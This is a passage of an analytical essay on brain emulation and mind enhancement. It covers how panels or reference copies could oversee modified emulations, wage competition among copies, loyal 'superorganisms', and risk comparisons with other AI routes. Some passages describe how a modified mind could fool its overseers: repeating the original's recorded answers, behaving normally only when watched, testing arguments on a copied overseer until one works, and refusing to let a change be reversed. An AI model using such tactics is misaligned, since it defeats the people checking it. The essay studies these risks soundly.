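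Brennan's own rules would stop her series early. He requires enhancement to have only moderate effects relative to each person's baseline, which he would measure from about age two. Larger changes would have to begin before birth or in early childhood, before a person had settled values to lose. If only a radical enhancement was available, he writes, "one should not proceed". His defence therefore applies to successive generations of children, whereas an emulation series would put one adult through every step.

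### Who could stop the series

A laboratory could keep an unmodified reference copy and let it veto each new version. Patheos' *Simulated Ethics and Brainmodding* (2012) describes a similar experiment, in which researchers alter one copy of each volunteer and keep the other as a control. A reference copy of the medical researcher would compare each version with herself, so on the figures above she would stop the series at the fourth step. Operators would have to restart her from the same backup for every decision, because she too would change if she ran for years.

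The Patheos post asks how confident people could be of recognising an altered self as superior, even if it was. The thirtieth version might claim that pure mathematics was the quickest way to cure the daughter's disease, and might even be right. If the reference copy vetoed every argument she could not follow, the enhancement could never go beyond what she could check. If she trusted the cleverer version, her veto would no longer protect anyone. She would also be unusually easy to manipulate. An emulation restarted from the same state and given the same inputs could respond identically, so anyone with the file could test arguments on it until one worked. Denying the modified version access to the file would help, but that version would still remember how the original thought.

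Testers could instead compare each version with the original's recorded answers and end the series when the total difference passed a limit. This would catch a slow drift that step-by-step approval misses, and nobody would have to win an argument with the modified mind. But a version could remember the original's answers and repeat them even if it no longer believed them. Testers could watch how it behaved, but it might act as the original would while it thought they were watching. It would also face choices the original had never imagined, so there would be no recorded answers to compare.

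Backups make it easy to reverse a modification, but a version that approves of itself will not ask for this. Operators could agree in advance to pause each new version after a year and restart the previous one, which would read the records and decide whether its successor should continue. The previous version would be free of the latest change but not the earlier ones, and much of the record might come from a successor clever enough to know what would persuade it. Commercial pressure would also make reversal harder. Brennan wants long gaps between enhancements, partly to keep society from relying on the enhancements, but a company that earned money from an enhanced emulation would have a strong incentive to shorten those gaps.

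Lyreskog and McKeown propose that people facing transformative enhancements should have a network of co-decision-makers. A panel of different people would be harder to predict than a single reference copy, and its members would not all share the donor's blind spots. It could also hold the backups and check the record of requests for consent. Chomanski noted that the evidence that review committees protect research subjects is weak, but even a conscientious panel would eventually meet a version whose reasoning it could not follow. It could ask the twenty-ninth version to explain the thirtieth, the twenty-eighth to explain the twenty-ninth, and so on down to a version it understood. But each version would already share most of the changes it was explaining, so the panel would rely on the chain of approval it was supposed to check.

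The panel could refuse any change its members did not understand, however persuasive the case for it sounded, so that they would not have to out-argue the modified mind. This would best protect the donor's original wishes, but the enhancement would have to stop at about the limit of what the panel could understand.

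## What kinds of minds the route would lead to

A review panel could restrict its own laboratory to changes that the panel understood, but it could not bind other laboratories, or the employers and governments that might want emulations to work for them. Once emulations can earn money, the most common minds will be the ones that people pay to copy. Forecasts of what those minds would be like differ mainly on whether the minds keep competing with one another or somebody becomes powerful enough to stop the competition.

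### Copying until wages fall

The lawyer in Hanson's 1994 article fills her profession with copies of herself, each financed by a loan. An investor pays for a copy's hardware, and the copy repays the money from her wages. Another copy is worth making as long as lawyers earn more than the lowest wage she would accept. Each copy adds to the supply of lawyers, so wages fall until they reach that minimum. Lawyers who want more than that lose their jobs, even though the total number of lawyers has risen.

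Hanson told Gizmodo that the wage for a job would fall to the cost of an emulation's hardware, plus its share of the cost of training, plus whatever extra it takes to get two productive emulations to compete for the job. Leaving out the last item, the hourly wage is

w = c + T/(nH).

Here c is the hourly cost of computing, T is the cost of training one emulation, n is the number of copies that share the training cost, and H is the hours each copy works. Suppose c is $2, T is $1 million and H is 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work.

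| Copies sharing the cost of training | Hourly wage that covers costs |
|---|---|
| 1 | $102 |
| 10 | $12 |
| 100 | $3 |
| 10,000 | $2.01 |

A human lawyer who charged $100 an hour could compete with a single trained emulation but not with ten copies of it.

Emulations that accept the same low pay then compete on output. Suppose copies of one donor draft five contracts an hour and copies of another draft four. If computing costs $2 an hour, each contract costs the faster group 40 cents and the slower group 50 cents. At a price of 45 cents, the faster group can afford more copies and the slower group cannot pay for the ones it has. A few donors could therefore supply most of the population. According to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Hanson expects a few hundred to a thousand donors, each with perhaps billions or even trillions of copies. In his book *The Age of Em*,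 emulations work most of the time, and most are at least 50 subjective years old, the age at which he expects them to be most productive. Most are also temporary copies that end after a short task.

The same competition would select for certain values. Hanson expected the most successful emulations to value life even when it was hard, and to regard the deletion of a recent copy as no worse than forgetting a drunken party. They would have little interest in raising children, because copying an adult is cheaper. They would still take any leisure that made them more productive. Lenders could speed up this selection by looking for capable people with extreme or pliable values, since their copies would be the most likely to repay a loan.

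The economist Bryan Caplan asked on Econlib (2016) why employers would not go further and copy the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life. If they did, the population would resemble ordinary people much less than Hanson supposes. A commenter in *Superintelligence 18*, an online discussion of Bostrom's book, thinks employers would not need to be so selective, because many people might agree to be copied on low wages. That may be true of the first copies, but Caplan's objection becomes stronger as competition continues, because employers could choose from everyone who had agreed.

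This outcome requires copying but no modification. It also requires much cheaper computing, since $2 an hour is a ten-thousandth of the lowest estimate for an emulation today. According to a passage from the book, published on Econlib, enough emulations must also be willing to copy themselves, and they must not organise to keep wages up. Governments could also limit copying or set a minimum wage.

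The strongest objection is to Hanson's assumption that people would learn to copy brains before they could build human-level artificial intelligence. If other software could draft the contract for ten cents, nobody would hire the lawyer's copies at 40. Hanson accepted that cheap artificial intelligence would end the era of emulations, and that learning to modify minds substantially might end it too. In a later exchange, *A Few Places Will Let Ems Go Wild*, he said that emulations would eventually make their brains smarter but doubted that this would matter much.

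People who never became emulations would lose most of their earnings. Hanson's 1994 article argued that they could still grow richer if they owned shares in the companies that lent to emulations. *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?*, a guest article in Scientific American, questions this because much cleverer emulations would find a way to take the income. Hanson compared such a takeover to short people killing all the tall people in one night. Short people don't do this, partly because blond people might be next and partly because some of their best friends are tall. The comparison is reassuring only if emulations and humans remain friends and depend on the same laws, which would be difficult if one group lived a thousand times faster than the other.

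### Groups that accept deletion

The emulations Hanson describes mostly act in their own interest. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that they would lose to superorganisms, which are groups of related emulations ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims.

Part of the advantage comes from replacing tired copies with fresh ones, which Shulman thinks could multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. A copy that wants to go on living has a reason to resist being replaced, but a member of a superorganism would accept it. A superorganism could also keep its members loyal by testing one copy thoroughly, saving it, and running short-lived copies of the saved version, deleting each before experience changed its mind. Even a modest advantage would let the group outbid everyone else for computers where wages barely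 cover the cost of hardware.

Superorganisms would also find it easier to pay for modifications. If an enhanced emulation copies itself freely, its wages fall to the cost of running it, and the people who paid for the failed trials never recover their money. Patents might prevent this, but piracy would be very tempting. A superorganism could limit its own numbers and keep the profits without relying on courts to enforce patents.

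None of this requires a modified brain. Some people already think they would survive as a copy, and others, such as soldiers, would give their lives for a cause. Shulman adds that even a selfish emulation has a reason to make its copies loyal to one another. If Ann is about to split into two copies and cares equally about both, she will do best if each copy cares as much about the other as about itself. Training could strengthen that loyalty, and modification might strengthen it further.

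A country could ban superorganisms, but Shulman doubts the ban would last. An economy run by emulations might double in size every few weeks, so a country without superorganisms could soon fall far behind. It might also be in danger of attack. Shulman imagines two powers with weapons of mass destruction, where whichever strikes first would destroy the other but lose 90 per cent of its own population in retaliation. Ordinary people would dread such a war, but a superorganism could replace its losses with new hardware built from the spoils.

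Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that sharing values is hard and gets harder as groups grow. Teams and firms share values more than nations do, and people who want the same thing can still coordinate badly. He thinks ordinary contracts would secure most of the gains, because an emulation could agree before being copied that the copy would end when it could no longer pay for its hardware. A group that keeps returning to one saved version would also learn less. If one copy spends a year on patents and another on bridges, there may be no way to combine what they have learned in one mind.

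Hanson's best point is about learning. Shulman allows for saving a new version after training, but each saved version contains the experience of only one line of copies. Contracts seem weaker than loyalty, because a copy that agreed to die may change its mind when the time comes, and somebody then has to enforce the agreement. Superorganisms the size of a team or a company therefore seem plausible if copying is cheap, but the argument does not show that one would grow to the size of a country or the world.

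### When enjoyment does not pay

Hanson's workers and Shulman's superorganisms would still have recognisably human minds. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom considered what might happen if competition also acted on the parts of a mind.

In one of Bostrom's scenarios, emulations outsource their thinking. *Technology will destroy human nature* quotes a passage in which an emulation might first buy its arithmetic from a specialised program, then its use of language and eventually its decisions, because each program works better and costs less than the part of the brain it replaces. In the end a network of programs does all the work, and perhaps none of it is conscious. In Bostrom's other scenario, minds stay whole but lose their pleasures. Jokes, music and friendship take time and computing power, and a mind that did without them could use both for work.

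*Technology will destroy human nature* draws a comparison with an experiment that the biologist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues published in 1967. They put a virus's genetic material in a test tube with everything it needed to copy itself, and repeatedly moved some copies to a fresh tube. The strands that copied fastest took over. After 74 transfers they had lost 83 per cent of their length, because strands in a test tube do not need the genes for infecting a cell.

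Small differences in spending would be enough to produce a similar effect among minds. Suppose that two groups start with equal wealth. One reinvests everything and grows by 10 per cent in each period, while the other spends a little on enjoyment and grows by 9 per cent. After n periods the second group's share of the total is

1.09ⁿ / (1.09ⁿ + 1.10ⁿ).

That is about 29 per cent after 100 periods and 1 per cent after 500. The second group has still become richer in absolute terms, so it need not die out as long as the law protects its property. It would be at risk if the first group could take that property, or if both groups had to bid for the same limited supply of energy and hardware.

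Copying alone could lower wages, but emulations would probably have to be modified to lose consciousness. An exact copy would keep all the donor's capacities, including the capacity for enjoyment, so employers who could only copy would have to look for donors who needed little leisure. To remove a capacity, someone would have to know how to take a mind apart and put it back together.

Enjoyment may also be useful. Koene (2011), in *Embracing competitive developments*, argues that a thinking being in a fiercely competitive world needs above all a consistent reward mechanism directed at survival. He expects some minds to learn to alter their own rewards. Those that rewarded themselves for doing nothing would soon lose out, but competition need not harm a mind that enjoyed productive work. This is a strong objection to the claim that competition would remove all pleasure. It is a weaker objection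 to the concern about outsourcing, because a program might do the same job without feeling anything, and nobody knows whether any kind of work requires consciousness.

Bostrom concluded that only global coordination could reliably prevent such outcomes. He uses the term "singleton" for a single authority able to achieve this, such as a world government or a dictator. Shulman thinks superorganisms would make a singleton easier to create, because copies of one loyal mind could staff an entire army, civil service and police force. There could be a police officer for every resident, and regular resets would prevent the officers from changing their views. Such a force could protect either a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny.

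### Better societies, or permanent ones

In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, uses the term "digital people" for emulations and similar minds. He expects societies of digital people to be either much better or much worse than ours.

Digital people's lives could be better partly because they would live in programmed surroundings. Nobody would have to be ill or hungry, and the program could prevent people from hitting each other. Digital people could also learn more about themselves. Someone wondering whether to take up meditation could have a copy try it for several years and then compare the two lives. Someone worried about prejudice could have copies hear the same argument from speakers of different apparent races and see whether their conclusions differed. These benefits depend on copying people and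 controlling their surroundings, and do not require modifying the brain.

Modification might make lives happier still. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, suggest that evolution has given people stronger pains than pleasures, because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal improves them nearly as much. Designers could give digital minds pleasures as intense as the worst pain and remove the boredom that makes pleasures fade. Shulman and Bostrom warn that such radical changes could destroy an existing person's identity, so it might be easier to build new minds that way from the start.

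The strongest objection to these hopes is that whoever controls the computer decides who benefits. Shulman and Bostrom point out that an owner could delete an "obsolete" mind and immediately replace it with one that earns more on the same hardware. Karnofsky warns that a server owner who could run anything on it could copy people, experiment on them and force them to work. Digital people would need enforceable rights before they could safely enjoy the advantages.

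That control could also last. In a later post, *Weak point in “most important century”*, Karnofsky suggests that no ruler has ever fixed a society in place for good because rulers die, new generations bring new values, and no government can watch everyone. Disasters also upset governments' plans, and elected governments usually want to improve things rather than freeze them. But digital people need not age, and whoever ran their server could observe everything they did. With only backups and control of the hardware, the operator could even have the server reset the whole society whenever a banned change occurred, such as a new party taking power.

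Karnofsky adds that a free society has to avoid this fate again and again, while a society that falls into it may never get out. If the risk were 1 per cent each century, the chance of avoiding it for 10,000 years would be about 37 per cent. If the society ran a thousand times faster than ours and the risk depended on its own subjective time, those 10,000 years would pass in ten calendar years.

Karnofsky regards competition between societies as the most likely obstacle, because a government with complete control at home can still be attacked from outside. Competition might end if one power gained a lead equivalent to several centuries of research, if the great powers divided up space by treaty, or if distant settlements were much easier to defend than to attack. If competition continued, the future might still be predictable, with the hardest-working and most aggressive minds spreading everywhere.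 A society might also deliberately protect diversity to keep its future open. Karnofsky says he is "far from confident in the thinking here".

Hanson's point about learning gives another reason for doubt. A society that resets itself whenever something important changes also loses what it might have learned from the change, so a rival that kept learning could overtake it, if any rivals were left.

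### What the hopeful outcome requires

In the most hopeful outcome, enhanced minds descended from people still care about what people care about, and use their greater abilities to decide carefully what should happen next. Shulman suggests working towards this by selecting, testing and educating the first emulations so that they are benevolent. They could then form the superorganisms that bring competition under control. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman, Anna Salamon calls emulation "not a stable resting point" but thinks it may help people build safe artificial intelligence before something else replaces it.

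For this to work, the first emulations would have to reproduce their donors' feelings as faithfully as their reasoning, although the structures beneath the cortex may be harder to model. Each later modification would have to preserve values almost perfectly, because small losses add up over a long series.

Careful testing also takes time, which a laboratory with competitors may not have. Shulman warns that if a modification made emulations more productive but more likely to go mad, competition could force everyone to adopt it. A laboratory that tested each change for 13 years would probably lose its customers to one that tested for 100 hours. The careful laboratory therefore needs a large lead or an agreement that restrains its competitors.

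The main weakness of the hopeful case is that a group powerful enough to hold back all its competitors could also impose its own values permanently. Karnofsky's good outcome needs more patience and wisdom than people have today, and he hopes digital people could develop them by experimenting on their own lives. But somebody would have to set up the first protections and hand over power before digital people had developed those qualities.

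Faithful copies of wise people could achieve some of this without enhancement. They could spend subjective centuries thinking about a problem, and their values would change only through experience. Modification would be necessary only if the problem were too hard for any existing person, however long they worked on it.

### Why the first choices could last

If a few donors supply most of the population, the choice of donors matters greatly. In *Uploading Brain into Computer*, Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018) propose a selection process modelled partly on the one for early American astronauts. They want volunteers from all over the world, aged between 21 and 65, who are happy, compassionate and more interested in other people's welfare than in power. They would prefer someone good at noticing new problems to someone good at solving set ones, because programmers could add software for solving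 set problems. Finalists would live with the researchers for as long as the budget allowed, so that the researchers could see how they behaved day to day and the finalists would have time to withdraw.

They would exclude people with dementia, any of several psychiatric diagnoses or a conviction for violence. They would also exclude the research team and their relatives, who might feel pressure to take part. They would like to upload several people from different backgrounds at once, preferably including a team of AI safety researchers who could respond if one emulation became dangerous.

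Choosing several donors seems wise, since copies of one person share that person's blind spots. The rest of the process depends on Feygin and colleagues' assumption that an emulation inherits its donor's character exactly. If the emulation's makers got the slow rules of learning wrong, a kind donor could produce an unkind emulation. Months of shared living also can't show how someone would behave with a million copies and very few limits on their power. Investors might also ignore the process and look for the pliable workers Hanson describes.

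Hanson expected the first few dozen emulations to have a lasting advantage if scanning was expensive or computing was cheap. They would have more experience than later arrivals, and employers would already know their work. If the number of copies doubled every month, a donor with a year's head start would have 4,096 copies for every one of a newcomer's. Numbers would not protect the early donors from a more productive person, whose copies could multiply just as quickly. Training would protect them better. In the earlier example, 10,000 trained copies can each work for $2.01 an hour, while a newcomer's first copy has to charge $102. Investors would back the newcomer only if they expected to sell thousands of copies.

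An early modification could be even harder to replace than an early donor. Once it became standard, experimenters would test later changes on brains that already had it. If they discovered that it had made emulations slightly less honest, they would have to redo every change made since. Meanwhile, the affected emulations would be doing much of the world's work, and they might not agree that the modification was a fault.

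Keeping unmodified versions would make it possible to reverse the changes. A stored file cannot object to anything, though, and its knowledge would become out of date. If a few unmodified emulations were kept running, they would stay informed and could compare themselves with their successors. Running one continuously at $2 an hour would cost about $17,500 a year. A government or a charity could easily afford that, but a company would have little reason to pay it if contracts sold for 45 cents each and the emulation could draft only four an hour, earning $1.80.

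## Whether to pursue, delay or avoid this route

Governments and charities already make choices about this route when they fund the brain maps and neuron experiments that emulation would need. They can support that work without wanting anyone to make an enhanced copy of a person. But the same results could help someone else build a different kind of mind, possibly well before the first human emulation runs.

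### What the research could offer

Much of the scientific value would come before anyone scanned a human donor. Zanichelli and colleagues propose starting with small animals and combining complete wiring maps with whole-brain recordings and experiments that disturb particular neurons. Researchers would then use those animals to develop software that infers what a neuron does from its structure and molecules. A working computer model of a mouse brain would let them block one type of ion channel throughout a circuit, watch a seizure develop, and rerun the same seizure with a different channel blocked. Doctors might learn something about epilepsy even if the model never became a full emulation.

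Other arguments depend on emulating people. An emulation would start with a person's motives, which nobody knows how to write into an artificial mind. People may also soon face problems too hard for them, such as controlling very advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and more capable people might do better. Koene sees emulation as a way for people to keep adapting among fast-changing competitors. In 2023 the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes emerging technologies, held a workshop on whether emulation could arrive soon enough to make advanced AI safer.

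These two arguments are hard to combine. An emulation's familiar motives are a reason not to modify it, but a faithful emulation is no cleverer than its donor, and each modification that makes it more capable also makes its motives less certain.

### Bostrom's two transitions

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asked whether the world would be safer if emulation came before other kinds of machine intelligence. *Superintelligence 27*, a later instalment of the online guide to the book, lists three possible benefits and his doubts about them.

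People know a good deal about how human minds behave, so an emulation should be more predictable to them than an artificial mind. But they would know much less about a modified emulation, and engineers could design an artificial mind to be easy to understand. An emulation might also inherit human values, although human beings are often not very nice, and copying someone's values may require a more accurate emulation than copying their ability to do a job.

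The other possible benefit is that the world might change slowly enough for people to respond, if emulations were faster and more numerous than people but not much cleverer. Bostrom was not sure the change would be that slow, and a slower change would also give several rival groups time to build emulations.

A comment in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* suggests that change could be sudden because emulation would copy a finished design. Similarly, if an advanced civilisation had locked its technology away nearby, years of slightly better lock-picking would achieve nothing until one improvement opened the door. The amount of warning would depend on which part of emulation was ready last. If it was computing, emulations would spread gradually as prices fell, but if it was a rule of plasticity, computers might already be cheap enough for emulations to spread quickly.

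Emulation would also not be the last transition. Bostrom expected people or emulations to go on to build AI that the brain's design did not limit. If e is the risk of catastrophe when emulation arrives and s is the risk when more powerful AI follows, the total risk is

1 − (1 − e)(1 − s).

If e is 4 per cent and s is 20 per cent, the same as if AI had come first, the total is 23.2 per cent, so developing emulation first makes the outcome worse. It would be worthwhile only if emulations reduced s below 16.7 per cent.

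Bostrom thought emulations might make the later arrival of advanced AI safer. Emulations would already be fast and numerous when the AI appeared, so it would have less of an advantage over them, which should make it easier to control. Enhanced emulations might also be better at designing it safely. The group that led in emulation might be far enough ahead to work without close rivals.

He concluded that emulation would probably make the first transition safer, but that the overall effect was unclear once he included the second. He thought promoting emulation made more sense for someone who doubted that ordinary people could learn to control AI and who expected the two technologies to arrive at about the same time, and less sense for someone who worried about neuromorphic AI.

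### Why partial success could be dangerous

To emulate a brain, researchers need to know its wiring, the rules for its fast and slow changes, the chemistry of mood and much else. They will probably work these out one at a time, because some parts of the brain are far easier to study than others. Long before they can emulate a whole brain, they may know how a piece of cortex learns so much from so little experience. An AI company could then use that learning rule in its own network without waiting for the rest. The result might learn as well as a person but lack the feelings that make most people care about one another.

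On this argument, a complete emulation could be very valuable, but a project that solves only some of the problems could do more harm than one that solves none. Since an emulation project is much more likely to stop partway than to finish, the research is harmful on average.

Researchers could try to avoid this outcome in several ways, but each has a serious drawback. They could work in secret, but a project lasting decades would need a large staff, some of whom would leave for other jobs. They could copy the brain without trying to understand it, but anyone able to copy a whole brain could first copy a small piece of cortex and train it. They could leave out the slow rules, but a frozen emulation would have few uses that existing AI doesn't already have.

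Engineers could also use machine learning to fill the gaps in their knowledge, which might be the worst choice. They can easily reward an emulation for performing well, but they would struggle to test whether it learns the way its donor did. So they would tend to find a learning rule that works rather than the donor's own. The emulation might pass for the donor for half a minute, then become steadily less human as it learned.

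The history of AI suggests that the danger has been small so far. Neuroscience inspired the first artificial neural networks, and convolutional networks, which process images, borrowed from studies of vision. But neuroscience contributed little to most later advances, including the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Temporal-difference learning, a method of learning from rewards, came from psychology and mathematics in 1988. Neuroscientists didn't find dopamine signals that matched it until 1997.

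Suppose neuroscience accounts for 3 per cent of progress in AI, and a $100 million emulation programme makes up 7 per cent of a year's relevant neuroscience. The programme would then contribute 0.21 per cent of a year's progress in AI, or about 18 hours' worth.

This record is only partly reassuring, because neuroscientists could not pass on learning rules that they had not yet discovered. An emulation programme that came close to success would contribute far more than neuroscience has on average in the past. Some investors already hope for such a discovery. Flourish, a company that has reportedly raised $500 million, aims to find the brain's core algorithm, according to one of its neuroscientists.

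The risk also varies between kinds of research. A wiring diagram does not show how synapses change, so better scanning should help neuromorphic AI less than better models of neurons would. Byrnes has defended connectomics on these grounds. The slow rules of plasticity are probably the most dangerous part of this research, and an enhanced emulation would also need them most.

### Eth's comparison of three routes

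Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, compared emulation with neuromorphic AI and with AI that programmers design from scratch. Like Bostrom, he ranked neuromorphic AI as the least safe, because it would be too untidy for programmers to give it chosen values and too unlike a person to have human ones. He drew safety as a J-shaped curve that falls at first as a design becomes more like a brain, then rises steeply as it approaches a copy of a real person.

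Eth considered emulation relatively safe because the brain tolerates small errors and psychiatrists already know how to look for dangerous traits in people. A single human-level mind also seems unlikely to seize control of the world, since none of the seven billion people then alive had done so. He expected the public to want unusually intelligent and ethical donors, whose emulations could work on the second transition. Fast emulations could also give an AI far more feedback about human values than living people could.

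He acknowledged that a competitive market might select profitable workers instead of ethical ones and push companies to neglect safety. Some of his other reassurances apply only to the first emulations. Psychiatric tests might miss the effects of a deliberate modification, and a million copies of one person could do things that one person cannot.

Eth wanted people to speed up emulation only if doing so would not make neuromorphic AI more likely to come first. He favoured developing nanoscale probes that could record from inside a living brain, because he doubted that slicing dead brains would ever reveal enough. Such probes would also help neuromorphic AI developers, but he expected those developers to need them less.

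Eth supported this by comparing two races. If emulation and neuromorphic AI are likely to arrive close together, a gain of a few years could easily put emulation ahead. Designed AI and neuromorphic AI are probably further apart, so a similar gain is less likely to change which comes first. The argument fails if useful partial results appear many years before a complete emulation, because the first race would then not be close. Eth and people who think the research is harmful disagree mainly about how long that interval would be, and nobody has good evidence about it.

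### An illustrative sum

Some invented figures show how much depends on this. Suppose that a research push makes it 2 percentage points more likely that emulation comes first and 6 points more likely that neuromorphic AI does, both at the expense of ordinary designed AI. Suppose also that the total risk of catastrophe is 12 per cent if emulation comes first, 25 per cent if neuromorphic AI does and 20 per cent if ordinary AI does. Call the two increases a and b, and the three risks R_E, R_N and R_O. The push then changes the overall risk by

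b(R_N − R_O) − a(R_O − R_E).

The first part is 6 per cent of 5 points, or 0.30 points of added risk. The second is 2 per cent of 8 points, or 0.16 points of risk avoided. On balance, the push adds 0.14 points of risk.

Changing any one of the five inputs far enough reverses the result.

| Input | Value assumed | The push lowers risk if this is |
|---|---|---|
| Added chance that emulation comes first | 2 points | above 3.75 points |
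| Added chance that neuromorphic AI comes first | 6 points | below 3.2 points |
| Risk if emulation comes first | 12% | below 5% |
| Risk if neuromorphic AI comes first | 25% | below 22.7% |
| Risk if ordinary AI comes first | 20% | above 21.75% |

Raising the estimated risk from ordinary AI from 20 to 22 per cent would therefore be enough to justify the push. Nobody can estimate such a risk to within two points, so the calculation cannot settle whether to fund emulation research in general, but it is more useful for comparing projects. With these risks, a project helps only if it makes neuromorphic AI less than 1.6 times as likely to arrive first as emulation. Cheaper scanning might meet that condition, but a general theory of how the cortex learns probably would not.

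The 12 per cent figure also depends on emulations making the second transition much safer. If they did not, and the total risk was 23.2 per cent as in the earlier example, emulation would be worse than ordinary AI too. The push would then add about 0.36 percentage points of risk.

### Which technology arrives first

If ordinary AI is almost certain to come first, both increases in the sum shrink towards zero and the push makes hardly any difference. Forecasts in late 2026 mostly suggest that ordinary AI will come first, though they vary widely. When Eth wrote in 2017, common estimates for human-level AI ranged across the whole century. Many people now expect it within 20 years, and some within five to ten.

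Even 20 years would leave little time for emulation, since Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation is the late 2040s and his pessimistic one is near the end of the century. Emulation would come first only if AI progress slowed and brain research went unusually well, or if governments spent as heavily on emulation as companies now spend on AI.

Even with advanced AI, researchers might need three to 12 months to find the rules that neurons follow, two to four months to test them in mice, and another two to four to scan a person. The total is seven to 20 months if nothing goes seriously wrong, and checking for slow changes in character would take longer.

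By then an emulation would be an expensive way to get thinking done. At $40,000 an hour, in the middle of the earlier estimates, it would cost 200 times as much as a professional who charges $200 an hour. If it ran at five times human speed for the same hourly price, it would still cost 40 times as much for the same work. Its 20,000 chips could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model, assuming each copy needs eight to 16 chips.

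Engineers might reduce the computation needed by training a smaller neural network to imitate the emulation. Joseph Carlsmith's central estimate in 2020 was that matching the brain's abilities takes about 10¹⁵ operations a second, hundreds of times fewer than a detailed emulation needs. But a network that imitated a few seconds of behaviour might not reproduce how a person's beliefs change over years, and operators would have to run the original emulation for a long time to train it.

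An emulation's human values might justify the expense of building one, but developers can learn about human values more cheaply by interviewing living people, and language models have already learned a great deal about human morality from human writing. Developers can also inspect and test an AI more freely than a person. An emulation would therefore be most useful for tasks that require a particular human being, and there may be few of these in a crisis over AI.

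An international pause in AI development might give emulation time to catch up. Suppose that the pause has a constant chance h of collapsing each month and that emulation takes T months to develop. A programme that brings emulation forward by d months, where d is small, raises the chance that it arrives before the collapse by about

h × d × e^(−hT),

where e is now the mathematical constant 2.718. This is largest when h is 1/T. If T is 12 months and earlier research worth $100 million saves 0.3 months, the increase is at most 0.9 per cent. Suppose further that there is a 1 per cent chance of a pause in which emulations would be useful, and that they would then reduce the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points. The $100 million would lower the overall risk by about nine in a million.

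If the catastrophe would kill everyone, that small reduction would still save more than 70,000 lives in expectation. This figure is a product of guesses, so it should not persuade anyone to spend the money. But it shows that a small chance of being useful is not enough reason to dismiss the research. A funder would need to compare the research with other ways of reducing the same risk.

The claim that emulation will come too late also weakens the claim that research on it is dangerous. If designed AI has already matched people at everything, partial knowledge of the brain can no longer make human-level AI arrive sooner, although it might still improve later systems. A late arrival also matters little to someone who wants to be cleverer for their own sake, just as people still learn chess although computers play it better. That person could benefit from the delay, because others would have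 time to solve more of the problems with testing and consent first.

### The genetic alternative

Benson-Tilsen's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* favors putting the effort into a genetic approach, in which researchers would make a cell containing many of the gene variants linked to high intelligence test scores, then use it to conceive a child.

The expected gain depends on how well genes predict scores. If a genetic score explains a share v of the differences between people, and researchers raise that score by r standard deviations, intelligence should rise by about

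r × √v

standard deviations. Existing scores explain about 12 per cent of the differences, so raising one by ten standard deviations would add about 3.5, or roughly 50 IQ points. That is half of Benson-Tilsen's goal of seven. It also assumes that the effects keep adding up in combinations that no living person has, and there are no such people to check it against.

The main technical obstacle is epigenetic. Chemical marks on DNA help control which genes are active, and the cell needs the right marks for a healthy child to develop. Nobody yet knows how to produce these marks reliably. The method would also be slow. A child born in 2035 would be 25 in 2060, well after many people expect human-level AI, so anyone who rejects emulation for arriving too late should doubt this method for the same reason.

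Benson-Tilsen admits that the baby cannot consent, and answers that parents could also select for exceptional health and sanity. That would make a good life more likely, but it would not be consent. No child consents to being conceived, but most parents do not expose their children to the risks of a new technique. A brain donor can at least agree to a scan. The copies made from the scan are in some ways worse off than the child, because the child would be a legal person with a family, and nobody could restart the child after an unwelcome answer.

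Editing genes in adults would avoid the problem, because adults could decide for themselves. Benson-Tilsen expects it to add two or three standard deviations at best, which would still be an enormous gain for most people.

A failed genetic programme would also be less dangerous to other people than a failed emulation programme. A partly successful genetic programme would produce somewhat cleverer people whose brain size was still limited by the skull. Benson-Tilsen warns that a partly successful emulation could amount to a major advance in AI, with no such limit on its size. For a society that wants more able people, genetic methods therefore look like the better choice, although a mistake could still harm a child for life.

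### A programme that could stop

Researchers could delay human enhancement while continuing some of the research that leads towards it. They could work in stages and agree before each one which results would make them stop. Funders should write those results into the contract, because a laboratory that had spent $50 billion on a scan would be tempted to describe a bad result as only a temporary setback.

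The programme would start with worms and flies, and move on to mice once the emulations could both learn and react. Researchers would publish their predictions before testing them on animals not used to tune the model. If the emulations remained inaccurate until modellers added almost every molecule, scale separation would have failed and the programme should not proceed to people.

Another reason to halt would be discovering a learning rule that made ordinary AI much more capable. Researchers would already know the rule by the time they had tested its effect on AI, so stopping then might be too late. Independent reviewers should therefore examine plans for experiments on slow plasticity before they begin, and be able to reject them. Brain mapping could continue in the meantime.

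Before anyone scanned a person, both emulated mice and modified mice would need to live out a normal lifespan without unexplained changes in memory or behaviour. If harm kept appearing late in life in mice that had passed every earlier test, researchers would have no basis for trusting the same tests in people.

The next stage would be to run unmodified human emulations, with the safeguards already described. The first donors should be people close to death, who have the least to lose from a destructive scan. Operators would run one emulation of each donor at about human speed and would not hire it out. If an emulation suffered lasting distress or mental decline that the operators could not repair, they should stop scanning new donors and look after the existing emulations.

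A few good results would not prove the method safe. If none of n emulations goes wrong, the true failure rate could still, at 95 per cent confidence, be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Even if every emulation succeeded, the true failure rate could, at 95 per cent confidence, still be as high as 63 per cent after three attempts, 26 per cent after ten and about 10 per cent after 30. Thirty scans would be unaffordable at present prices, so a trial of that size would have to wait until scanning became much cheaper.

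Only then would researchers try small, reversible changes, starting with the simulated effect of a familiar drug at an ordinary dose. The effect would wear off on its own, so researchers would not have to restore the emulation from a backup. The emulation would therefore keep its memories and could compare how it felt before, during and after. Researchers would wait for each change to wear off before trying another.

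Researchers should halt this stage if any effect outlasts its cause, particularly a change in what the emulation cares about. They should also halt if the emulation agrees to a temporary change and then refuses to let it end. The emulation might have good reasons for refusing, but until the researchers can tell whether it is refusing for those reasons or because of the change itself, they should not make any modification permanent or build another on top of it.
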